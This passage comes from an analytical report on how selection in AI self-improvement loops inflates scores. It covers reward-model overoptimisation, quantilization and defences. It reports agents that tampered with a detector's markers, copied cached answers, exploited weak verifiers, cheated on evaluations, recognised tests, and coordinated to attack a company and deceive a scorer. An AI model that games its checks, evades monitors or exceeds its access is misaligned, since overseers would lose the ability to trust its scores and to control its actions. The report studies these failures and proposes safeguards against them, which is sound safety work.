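Suppose the trick leaves a candidate 10 points less able than average, and the other candidates follow the 800-task example. The winner's measured lead keeps rising as the number of candidates grows from 10 to 1,000. Its expected real lead is 3.9 points with 10 candidates, peaks at 5.1 points with about 60, drops below zero at around 600, and is −3.2 points with 1,000.

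The best number of candidates, K, depends mostly on how common the trick is. If 1 candidate in 100 uses it, the best K is about 10, and the expected lead is only 2.7 points. A loop whose proposer has read the tests could easily produce the trick more often than one that makes random edits, and the rate may change during a run, so nobody can use this model to choose the best K in advance.

As a simple precaution, the operator should inspect any candidate with an unusually large measured lead before accepting it. In the model, the best of 1,000 ordinary candidates has a measured lead of 11.2 points on average, so a lead of 40 points is much better evidence of a trick than of talent. This check would miss a trick worth 12 points.

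### The reward-model curves of 2022

The best-known measurements of a goal that rises and then falls come from chatbot training. Developers commonly train chatbots on the scores of a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Measuring real preferences at every stage would be expensive, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers to train and check proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a GPT-3 language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

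They optimised for the proxy score in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws several answers and keeps the one that the proxy rates highest, as a loop does when it picks among K candidates. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's weights step by step so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the best of K answers it is ln K − (K − 1)/K, or 5.9 for K = 1,000 and 10.0 for K = 60,000. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely followed

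- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
- d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are fitted constants that differ between the two methods and between proxies. The first curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The second peaks at about 37 per cent of the distance at which the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is unusually good evidence for a fitted curve.

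Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score started falling later. Surprisingly, the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

In their 2022 work, Gao and colleagues also relate these terms to the four Goodhart effects. If normally distributed noise were the only problem, the gold score would rise whenever the proxy score rose. Regressional effects can therefore explain why the gold score rises less than the proxy score, which shows in α, but not why it later falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mainly to the extremal effect, since optimisation pushes the answers away from those on which the proxy was trained. They expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their data. They expect no adversarial effects, because the models were too weak for adversarial strategies, but they caution that stronger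 models might not follow the same curves.

This assignment is an interpretation. As they acknowledge, noise that violates their assumptions could also cause the fall, and the power-law example above shows that independent noise with a thick enough tail produces the same shape. The curves show that the goal falls, but not which of these mechanisms is responsible.

### Tests on newer models

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), repeats the best-of-n experiment to study how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. The gold model has 70 billion parameters, and the proxies are built on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 4 billion. In the theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

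The experiments varied the number of comparisons, C, from 600 to 300,000 and selected among up to 8,192 answers. The highest gold score in that range followed the predicted form closely, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well (0.990), but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. With either form, more comparisons raise the peak very slowly. A gain proportional to √ln C would grow by only 40 per cent as C grows 500-fold.

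The theory also indicates how hard to select. Since selecting the best of K candidates produces a divergence of about ln K, the useful K grows with the number of comparisons, at a rate somewhere between square-root and linear. A loop that strengthens its search without improving its evaluator will eventually select harder than is useful.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) report a clear case of a model's rating falling as training continued. They trained Qwen3 models to judge pairs of stories, then used the judges' verdicts to train a story-writing model. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on Reddit votes, rated the stories in Elo points, a scale computed from pairwise contests. With a 4-billion-parameter training judge that reasons before its verdict, the writer's rating reached 803, then fell to 501 by step 460. A writer trained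 with an off-the-shelf judge of the same size was rated 542 at that step.

Training raised the reasoning judge's accuracy on a fixed set of human-written story pairs from 60.0 to 83.2 per cent. At every size, reasoning judges were more accurate than judges trained to give a verdict immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered immediately produced the better writer at its peak. Accuracy on ordinary stories did not predict how reliable a judge would be once a writer was optimising against it, which is a practical example of the extremal effect.

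The ranking of the two kinds of judge may not be reliable, because they differed in training method as well as format. The reference judge also answers straight away, like the judges that came out ahead, so it may have similar preferences to theirs. A limited follow-up with another judge was inconclusive.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a theoretical result that, for a broad class of best-of-n methods, performance on the goal inevitably rises and then declines as selection gets harder. That class presumably excludes the purely normal case, where performance on the goal never declines.

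No comparable curve seems to exist for agents that select their own successors, partly because of cost. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $350 to evaluate one agent on 60 tasks, a single choice among 1,000 agents would cost $350,000. The nearest evidence comes from reward models, but their scores may diverge from the goal gradually, while a benchmark that runs code can be accurate for every patch written to solve the task and completely wrong about one exploit. The rare-strategy model may therefore describe coding agents better than the smooth curves do.

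### Selecting less hard

The obvious remedy is to stop before the peak, and judging by the curves, stopping early seems to lose little of the gain. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula peaks at about 1,400 candidates. Reaching half the peak's distance d takes 12 candidates and gives three-quarters of the peak gain. Overshooting the peak by the same amount would take about 3.5 million candidates. For reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak's distance gives 85 per cent of the peak gain.

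Finding the peak is harder, since the proxy score keeps rising as the loop passes it. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had the gold score. A loop would need some measure of the goal that does not fail in the same way as the proxy score. If that measure is impractical to use on every candidate, the operator can still apply it to an occasional winner.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty worked like early stopping. It made the gold score level off sooner, but a model at a given distance from the original got the same gold score with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

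Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from the top fraction q of a large pool of candidates instead of taking the one with the highest score. No kind of candidate can then become more than 1/q times as likely as it was among the original proposals. If 1 candidate in 1,000 uses a trick, a random pick from the top 10 per cent has at most a 1 per cent chance of selecting a candidate that uses it.

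The price is part of the improvement. Under the assumptions of the rare-strategy example (800 tasks, a trick in 1 candidate per 1,000, and a loss of 10 points when it wins), the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance of picking the trick | Expected real lead, in points | Lead if no candidate used the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 1,000 | 63% | −3.2 | 8.4 |
| Random pick from the top 2% of 1,000 | 5% | 5.5 | 6.3 |
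| Random pick from the top 10% of 1,000 | 1% | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| Best of 60 | 6% | 5.1 | 6.0 |

Quantilizing at 2 per cent loses about 2 points if there is no trick and gains nearly 9 if there is one. Taking the best of 60 candidates does almost as well with 6 per cent of the testing. Making fewer candidates is usually the more sensible way to limit selection when each evaluation uses a lot of resources, and quantilizing makes more sense when scoring uses few.

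Quantilization's guarantee also depends on the original proposals being mostly harmless, and it weakens when quantilization is repeated in a loop. With q at 2 per cent, one round can make a bad kind of candidate up to 50 times as common as it would be without selection, and two rounds can make it up to 2,500 times as common.

The Darwin Gödel Machine already has some of this restraint in how it chooses parents. Its S-curve flattens near the top, so a childless agent that scored 95 per cent by a trick would be only about twice as likely to become a parent as a childless agent that scored 50 per cent without one. At the end of a run, however, the system names the agent with the highest score as its best, so it would choose the agent that used the trick over the one that didn't.

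## How can a successor raise its score without becoming more able?

In an example from Garrabrant, someone wants the algorithm that will do best on random inputs, and chooses among several by how well each does on some test inputs. The causal effect cannot occur here, because choosing an algorithm doesn't change its performance.

This exemption applies when a self-improvement loop chooses among existing programs by their test results, but not when it writes the next round's candidates, because it uses those results to write them. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, test results determine which agents become parents and also shape the next agent through o1's diagnosis of failed tasks.

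Garrabrant also suggests a way to tell the causal effect from the others. The causal effect disappears if one finds a case with a high score instead of acting to produce one. In a self-improvement loop, the operator could compare the proposals a model makes after reading the benchmark logs with those it makes without them. If scores overstate ability by more for the proposals made with the logs, the excess is causal. Nobody seems to have published numbers from such a comparison.

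### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases (intervening on a shared cause, on an intermediary or on the measure itself), and each has a counterpart in code.

Suppose the score M and the goal G each equal X, how thoroughly an agent checks its work, plus an independent error. If X has a variance of 9 across candidates and each error has a variance of 3, M and G have a correlation of 0.75. Careful agents score well, so the proposer writes the maximum amount of checking into every candidate. X is then the same for all of them, only the two errors still vary, and the correlation between M and G drops to zero. Intervening on this shared cause has made the agents better, but the score no longer helps the loop choose among them.

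Manheim and Garrabrant stress that this can happen without any mistake about how the world works. A builder may know exactly how wind speed varies from place to place and still change the wind by putting up many windmills in one area.

One intermediary on a coding benchmark is the patch that the agent submits. Suppose an agent finds the right fix for half the tasks but saves a fifth of those fixes to a path that the test program doesn't read, so it scores 40 per cent. An edit that corrects the path raises the score to 50 per cent, although the agent is no better at fixing code. The new score is more accurate, but it would be a mistake to count the 10-point rise as a gain in ability or to expect the same rise on work that doesn't use the benchmark's format.

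A more drastic intervention on the patch is to submit a stored answer, which makes the patch right however weak the agent is. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports this from self-improvement loops whose early runs had no sandbox. The workspace still held files from previous evaluations, so agents listed the directory, found the cached results and copied the expected answer for the current case word for word. The benchmark accidentally included a case that no agent could pass honestly, and the researchers discovered the copying because agents passed it. Deliberately adding a few such cases would be an easy precaution, since passing one is strong evidence of a leak.

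Manipulating the measure means changing what the scorer reads without changing the work. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) mentions earlier studies in which agents disabled assertions or falsified intermediate metrics. In a much less blatant case, also from *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, an edit reworded an agent's reports to suit the language model that scored them. The score rose, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The edit broke no rule, so a filter for forbidden actions would have let it through.

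### The agent that removed the markers

Zhang and colleagues documented a clear case of manipulation in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text, without calling the tool, when its context grew very long. In one example it reported that six tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, although it had run none. The invented text then stayed in the context. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, which developed the system with a university laboratory, the agent later treated such results as real evidence that its code had passed.

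Zhang and colleagues ran the loop for 150 iterations to remove this behaviour. They gave each agent up to 2 points on each of three SWE-bench tasks and averaged the results. An agent earned the first point if its log contained no invented tool use. Only then could it earn the second, for using tools in every call to the model. To detect invented tool use, they had the agent's code add special markers whenever a tool ran. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call.

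Agent 96 scored 1.67, or 5 of the 6 possible points. Its ancestors had improved the logging and tried several remedies, such as deleting invented tool use from the model's text when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues consider this a partial solution, not a hack. That seems fair, because deleting the text keeps false results out of the agent's later reasoning. But it also removes what the detector searches for, which raises the score separately from any real improvement, and we can't tell from the score how much the edit contributes to each.

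Agent 114 got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. The second recorded tool calls in a new structured format and removed the markers the detector relied on, despite an instruction not to change them. The model could still invent tool use, but the detector could no longer recognise it.

The score did not reveal this. Testing on more tasks would not have revealed it either, because the detector had stopped working on every task. The agent would have scored equally well on held-out tasks, so its inflation, the gap between the two scores, would have been about zero. A perfect score after two modifications was a good reason to inspect the code changes, and Sakana AI credits the discovery to the archive, which keeps a traceable record of them.

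It isn't clear that the agent was trying to fool the detector. A comment in the edited code describes the change as replacing text markers with a structured format, which a programmer might do for tidiness. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agent during self-modification, though the instruction to leave the markers alone may have revealed that they mattered. Selection would reward an innocent clean-up just as much if it had the same effect.

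Zhang and colleagues add that such hacking happened more often when the agent could see the detection code. This comparison separates the causal effect from luck in selection, and the result matches the causal account's prediction. They give no rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

### Flawed verifiers in mathematics

The agent in that experiment could edit the code that produced the evidence against it. Evolutionary program search usually prevents this. In AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, a language model rewrites the better-scoring programs from earlier rounds, and a fixed program supplied by the user scores the results. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues applied AlphaEvolve to 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and still saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in the set-up instead of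 solving the problem.

Some flaws came from checking a constraint at only a finite number of points when it should hold everywhere. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the verifier checks it at every hundredth. The function 0.1 − sin²(100πx) equals 0.1 at all of those points but falls to −0.9 halfway between them. A finer grid would reject this function but accept one that oscillates faster. A proof would show that the constraint holds at every point. Other flaws came from relying on cheap language models that gave unreliable answers.

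These cases may be partly extremal. AlphaEvolve's programs are often search procedures themselves, and one that can try millions of constructions within its time limit could find a gap in the grid by chance. If the language model had instead written a program to exploit how the verifier worked, the effect would be causal. Georgiev and colleagues report the loopholes without separating these possibilities, but a better verifier is the repair for both.

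*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) describes a similar problem in algebraic geometry. Some apparently perfect scores came from a weak test suite or a scoring defect, and AlphaEvolve's visual displays helped the researchers notice this. Mathematicians can often examine a finished construction without relying on its score, but nobody can inspect an agent's general ability so directly.

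### Separating the visible score from the one that selects

Another defence is to show the agent one score and select on a different one. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from Weco AI that does this. AIDE² improves an agent whose job is to improve other code.

AIDE² has two nested loops. In the inner loop, an agent receives some code and a metric, and tries changes until it has spent a fixed sum of money. It sees a public score for each attempt, then submits one solution. The system scores that solution on private data the agent never sees. An agent's grade is the average of its private scores over all tasks, with several runs of each task. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, and rewrites the incumbent's code. The rewrite becomes the new incumbent only if its grade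 is higher.

An agent training a classifier, for example, might try 200 variants and submit the one with the best public score, which would partly reflect luck. A rewrite that only made the agent better at finding variants that score well by luck would raise its public scores but not its grade.

The selection tasks covered machine-learning engineering, optimisation problems like those in programming contests, and improvements to the prompts and code around language models. The models stayed fixed, with Gemini 3 Flash in the inner loop and Claude Opus 4.7 in the outer one. In the main run, which took eight days, the outer agent made 99 proposals and the system accepted seven. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, the result of two years of human work, scored 0.749. In two further complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

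Across the three runs, about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the system rejected had beaten the incumbent on the public score. The choice of score therefore made a practical difference, but those rewrites didn't necessarily game the public score. If a rewrite and the incumbent were equally good, and the errors in the two scores were independent, a rewrite that lost on the private score would still win on the public score half the time.

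Tests on four outside benchmarks suggest that much of the improvement was real. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four and matched or beat the production agent. On ALE-Bench, a set of contest problems, it averaged 1,790 points, against 1,536 for the starting agent and 1,511 for the production agent. On FML-Bench, which uses machine-learning research code, it scored 19.9 per cent, about the same as the production agent's 19.6 and above the starting agent's 15.0.

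Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether an improved agent was better at making further improvements. They had the incumbent from step 47 control the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and compared it with the production agent in the same role. The final grades averaged 0.780 and 0.782. They call the result inconclusive because there were so few runs, and it does not support the idea that an agent with a higher grade is better at self-improvement.

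The separation between the scores is also incomplete. The inner agent cannot fit its solutions to the private score, but the outer agent sees the private grades before it writes the next version, so over many steps it can fit the inner agent to the private tasks.

The final agent's code included a patch that stopped a private scoring script from crashing on all of a task's test cases whenever one of them failed. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the evaluation when it might have exploited it. The repair looks sensible, but a solution that fails one case now scores higher than it would have before, so part of the rise in the grade may come from the patch. If a candidate's code can repair its scorer, it can presumably damage the scorer too.

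### Why reward hacking may have fallen

Srikanth and colleagues also tested for reward hacking on a kind of task that the selection benchmark did not include. The agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors, and saw only how fast each kernel ran in isolation. The researchers then inserted the kernels into training loops for a small language model and two kinds of image model, and measured how much of the speed-up remained. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel ran more than 1.02 times as fast in isolation but crashed in the training loop or kept less than half of its speed-up there.

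| Agent | Share of 38 cases counted as reward hacking | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% | 21 |
| Incumbent from step 47 | 39% | 15 |
| Final agent | 32% | 12 |
| Weco's production agent | 39% | 15 |

The final agent and the production agent differ by three cases, which could easily be chance. The fall from 21 cases to 12 is about two standard errors if the cases are independent, but they may not be, because the same kernel can be useful in more than one training loop.

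The measure also counts outcomes regardless of their cause, so a kernel written in good faith would count as a hack if it lost its advantage inside a larger program. An agent that rarely got any speed-up would have a low hacking rate, because a kernel has to be faster in isolation before it can count as a hack. The rate is therefore more informative when reported with the speed-ups that remained in training.

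Srikanth and colleagues call the decline in reward hacking emergent because the loop never measured it on these tasks. But selection on a private score penalises a closely related fault, because an agent that chases its public score at the expense of the real result gets a worse grade. A habit of avoiding this could well carry over to kernels, in which case the decline is roughly what the design should produce. Running the same loop with selection on the public score would test this by showing whether the hacking rate rises.

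There is also a simpler possible cause. In every prompt for writing code, the final agent uses a fixed message to remind the model that a private test it cannot see will decide the score, and that robust solutions are preferable. Adding this message to the starting agent and repeating the kernel test would take fairly little compute. The new penalty on candidates with unusually high scores is an unlikely explanation, because it never changed which solution the agent chose when Srikanth and colleagues replayed it on the runs from the outside benchmarks. They acknowledge that their results do not identify which rewrites lowered the rate.

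The kernel results come from a single line of agents, and the company tested its own system against its own product. The test follows a design that four of the five researchers had published earlier in the year. These limits don't invalidate the result, but an independent repetition would be more useful than further analysis of the same run. For now, the experiment is decent evidence that a loop can raise its score for dozens of steps without making reward hacking worse, but only weak evidence that hiding the selection score makes reward hacking less common.

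### What proposals can see and change

The most direct protection is to put the scorer out of the candidates' reach. Agent 114 could not have removed the markers if the code that added them had been outside the agent. *Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models improve the code around an agent, lets the model making the changes write only to the agent's code and its own working area. Each test runs a frozen copy of that code in a fresh workspace, with the answers and scoring fields removed from the task.

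Restricting what the proposer can read is harder, because a proposer that knows nothing about past failures can only guess at improvements. *Evo-Bench* treats access to the results of earlier validation runs as necessary for diagnosis, so it lets the proposer read them. It also checks whether the web content that agents retrieve contains known benchmark answers. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) adds the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent has finished. That seems more dependable than the study's other safeguard, a written rule against looking up solutions, since agent 114 was also given a written rule and broke it.

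Hidden tasks are useful even if the loop never selects on them. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search that scored 100 per cent for both working code and blocked attacks on 30 programming tasks, where the original system had a combined score of 46.7. It classes this result as reward hacking. The paper supports its own final system with scores on tasks that the proposer never saw, which were 86.7 on similar tasks and 66.7 on less similar ones. Hidden tasks can expose answers written for particular cases, but not a broken detector that gives every task full marks or a candidate that recognises what its evaluators are looking for.

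These restrictions matter more for the causal effect than the number of candidates does. If random edits produce an exploit once in 1,000 proposals, it takes about 700 independent proposals to have a better than even chance of getting at least one exploit. If a proposer that has read the tests produces an exploit once in ten proposals, seven are enough. Once the exploit is closed off, the number of candidates makes no difference.

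A causal effect can occur with a single candidate, whereas the winner's curse needs at least two because it depends on one outscoring another by luck. The Darwin Gödel Machine makes only one child per iteration, and the markers were gone after two modifications. Comparing fewer candidates would therefore have been a poor defence against agent 114, but keeping the markers out of its code would have stopped that exploit.

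## What changes when candidates have aims of their own or know they are being tested?

Selection rewarded agent 114 for removing the markers whether or not the model meant to fool the detector. In the adversarial effect, the agent also has an aim of its own and can work out how the loop selects candidates and plan around it. If one exploit is closed, the agent may then just look for another.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the adversarial Goodhart effect by where the agent's motive comes from. In adversarial misalignment, the agent already wants something different from the regulator, and it makes its own selection knowing that the regulator will later select on the score. In a cobra effect, the regulator creates the motive by rewarding a high score.

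### A feature that rides on the test's errors

Their model of adversarial misalignment is named after Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's warning that people will try to corrupt any indicator on which decisions depend. The regulator selects on M_R = G_R + X, and the agent selects on M_A = G_A · X. In a self-improvement loop, the agent could be the language model that writes the proposals. G_R is then a candidate's ability, X is the amount by which the test overstates that ability, and G_A represents whether the candidate contains a feature that the language model wants to pass on.

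Suppose each of these is either 1 or −1, independently of the others. There are eight equally common kinds of candidate:

| Ability G_R | Test error X | Feature G_A | Score M_R | Proposer's measure M_A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

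The proposer submits only the four kinds with an M_A of 1. Half of them have the feature, the same share as before, and their average ability is still zero. But the only kind that scores 2 has the feature, and the loop always selects that kind. Without the proposer's filter, the winner would have the feature half the time.

Someone inspecting the submitted candidates might even recommend the feature, because candidates with it score 2 points higher on average than those without it, although it does not improve ability.

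The loop loses no ability here because the winner's G_R is 1 with or without the filter. Any harm comes from the feature's later effects or from a stricter filter. A proposer that kept only very high values of M_A would favour large errors in both directions. If this doubled the error variance in the 800-task example from 3 to 6, the real lead of the best of 16 candidates would fall from 4.6 points to about 4.1.

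Manheim and Garrabrant state that M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over all states when X is normal, whatever its mean. But X also has to have a mean of zero and be independent of G_A. If X is independent but its mean isn't zero, the covariance is the mean of X times the variance of G_A, and the proposer can promote its feature to some extent before the loop selects anything.

If errors are normally distributed, the trick works better as the number of candidates grows. If the proposer includes the feature in exactly those candidates whose ability the test will overstate, then with 800 tasks and an ability spread of 3 points, the winner has the feature 71 per cent of the time among 4 candidates, 83 per cent among 16 and 97 per cent among 1,000. With 50 tasks and 16 candidates, the figure is more than 99 per cent. These are upper limits because no proposer can predict the random error in a single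 run, though it might well predict which candidates suit a set of tasks it has read.

### When the loop supplies the motive

In the normal cobra effect, the regulator's incentive adds the score, M_R, to the agent's original goal, G_A, so the agent now pursues G_A + M_R. The agent then finds and changes Y, a cause of the score that the regulator had ignored because it had never varied.

Suppose an agent cares only about saving effort. An honest improvement would raise its score by 3 points and take effort worth 2 points, while changing Y would raise the score by 5 and take effort worth 1. Without the incentive, the agent does neither. With it, the honest improvement has a net value of 1 and changing Y has a net value of 4, so the agent changes Y. The operator can fix this by putting Y out of reach or by making the effort needed to change it worth more than 4.

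Manheim and Garrabrant also describe a non-causal cobra effect, in which the agent responds to the incentive only by selecting. Suppose a loop compares four candidates on 50 tasks, but the proposer has a copy of the test and submits the best of 25 private drafts as each candidate. The winner is then the best of 100 drafts. By the earlier formulas, its measured lead over an ordinary draft averages 18.9 points and its real lead 3.0, compared with 7.8 and 1.2 for the best of four unselected drafts. The operator gets a better candidate, but the score overstates its lead by 15.9 points instead of 6.6.

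### Which cases need an aim

Selection can favour score-seeking habits that nobody intended, even when candidates have no aims of their own. For example, a habit of removing log markers spreads if it raises the score, just as a useful habit would. Manheim and Garrabrant's regressional, extremal and causal categories already cover this.

A candidate that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is harder to classify. An agent might check its work carefully only when it finds a test folder, because checking takes time and the loop has rewarded it only in tests. This conditional habit doesn't require an aim either. A candidate does have an aim if it behaves well in order to be selected and plans to do something else afterwards. Garrabrant's extreme example is an AI that does what people want while it lacks the power to take over.

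An outsider who influences what a benchmark contains can tilt selection towards the outsider's own purposes, and then only the outsider needs an aim.

A repair tends to last longer when a candidate's habit of exploiting a test arose by chance than when the candidate aims for a high score. Closing the exploit removes the advantage of a chance habit, and another exploit then has to turn up by chance. A candidate that aims for a high score has a reason to look for the next exploit. An operator can rarely tell the two cases apart from behaviour in a single test, so it is safer to watch what happens after the repair.

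### Recognising a test

The effect of conditional behaviour is easy to write down. Let a candidate perform Δ points better when it takes a task for a test. It recognises a fraction r of real tests and mistakes a fraction f of ordinary tasks for tests. Its expected score then exceeds its performance in ordinary use by

(r − f)Δ

If Δ is 10 points, r is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the gap is 8 points. If the tests look so much like ordinary work that r falls to 0.6 and f rises to 0.4, the gap falls to 2 points. The gap does not depend on the number of tasks, so a longer test only measures the wrong quantity more precisely. If the candidate recognises a held-out set as a test too, that set gives the same score on average and inflation averages zero, as it did for agent 114.

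Models can evidently tell tests from real use at least some of the time. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised alignment tests and often identified their exact purpose. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for evaluation awareness inside six open-weight models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair announcing a real user and the other an AI evaluator, and averaged the difference in each model's internal activations. This gave a direction along which they could score any other prompt.

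They then tried to separate real user conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, the score ranked a random conversation and a random test question correctly more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Picking the best of many layers inflates this figure somewhat, just as picking the best of many candidates inflates the winner's score. The measure may also partly reflect differences in style between conversations and benchmark questions. A control with random directions makes it unlikely that the result is entirely due to chance.

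The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 scored 3,000 answers from each model from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (a change of strategy because of it). At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers scored 0, and at most 0.2 per cent scored 2 or 3. The internal signal also poorly predicted which answers would mention a test. Its rank correlation with these mentions was below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six it was no higher than a random direction could produce. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activations towards the evaluation side during generation, the model mentioned tests more often.

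Post-training seems to make such remarks more common. For the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness was 0.9 per cent before fine-tuning, 3.4 per cent after the first stage and 6.1 per cent in the final reasoning version.

A loop should therefore not rely on candidates to announce that they have noticed a test. Rejecting every candidate that does so would favour those that notice and keep quiet as much as those that never notice. Heidari and colleagues did not measure whether the models performed differently when they took a prompt for a test, so their study provides evidence about r and f but not about Δ. Evaluators already treat the problem as a practical one, however. The study cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to judge a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it was being tested.

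### From weak models to models that cheat

Gao and colleagues ruled out adversarial effects for their weak 2022 models, but suggested that such effects might later come with a sudden change that breaks their fitted curves. Later evaluations support their caution about extrapolating, although those evaluations tested agents solving tasks, while the curves describe chatbot answers.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) states that an automated review of the model's reasoning found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. In most loops, deliberate underperformance is less worrying than cheating, because a candidate that hides its ability is usually not selected. Underperforming could benefit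 a candidate only where a high score brings extra restrictions or closer inspection.

By June 2026, cheating had become frequent enough to spoil METR's (2026) estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

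| How METR counts detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By leaving those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimate changes by a factor of more than 20 depending on how METR counts the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement, and believes from other evidence that the model is not far beyond its competitors.

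An ordinary benchmark score treats undetected cheating as the last row does, so a loop that selected on it would treat successful cheating as ability. Counting detected cheating as failure is better, but it favours cheating that is hard to detect. Suppose three candidates each solve 40 per cent of the tasks honestly, and two of them cheat on another 20 per cent, one clumsily and one carefully. The detector catches the clumsy cheat nine times in ten and the careful one once in ten. The honest candidate then scores 40 per cent, the clumsy cheat 42 and the careful cheat 58. The loop selects the careful cheat, even if no candidate was trying to avoid detection.

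METR has a similar concern about training. The model misbehaved openly, which METR finds reassuring because it suggests OpenAI would notice something worse. METR says it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to approve METR's account before publication, but METR reports that this did not change any of its conclusions.

According to the same evaluation, the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol can't be treated as a constant when modeling a self-improvement loop. Still, a candidate built on a model that cheats may already tend to exploit tests before the loop has selected for that tendency.

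### Agents that studied their scorer

The most elaborate case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks cannot be solved through the specified weakness. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why they did so.

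Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right string for any task, which would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would also read their records to see whether they had used the intended weakness. The agents spent days trying to understand and deceive this scorer, though OpenAI had never switched on such a check. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, reports in a summary with the same title that the most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, and that finding solutions to particular tasks was a lesser motive.

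This is closer to adversarial Goodhart than anything in the Darwin Gödel Machine, because the agents formed a theory of the selection rule and planned around it. They kept pursuing a passing score by new means when the old ones seemed closed, so it matters little to an operator whether they had an aim in any deeper sense. At least a fifth of the agents in METR's data showed clear interest in altering the records of their own work. In the cases METR saw, the agents wanted to mislead the automated scorer, and Greenblatt adds that they only rarely seemed to want to deceive people.

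The evidence has weaknesses. METR had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long, and left most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, and METR cannot rule out that it gave a misleading account. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. About 95 per cent of the agents involved in the incident ran on an unreleased model that METR describes as highly persistent, so other models might stop sooner.

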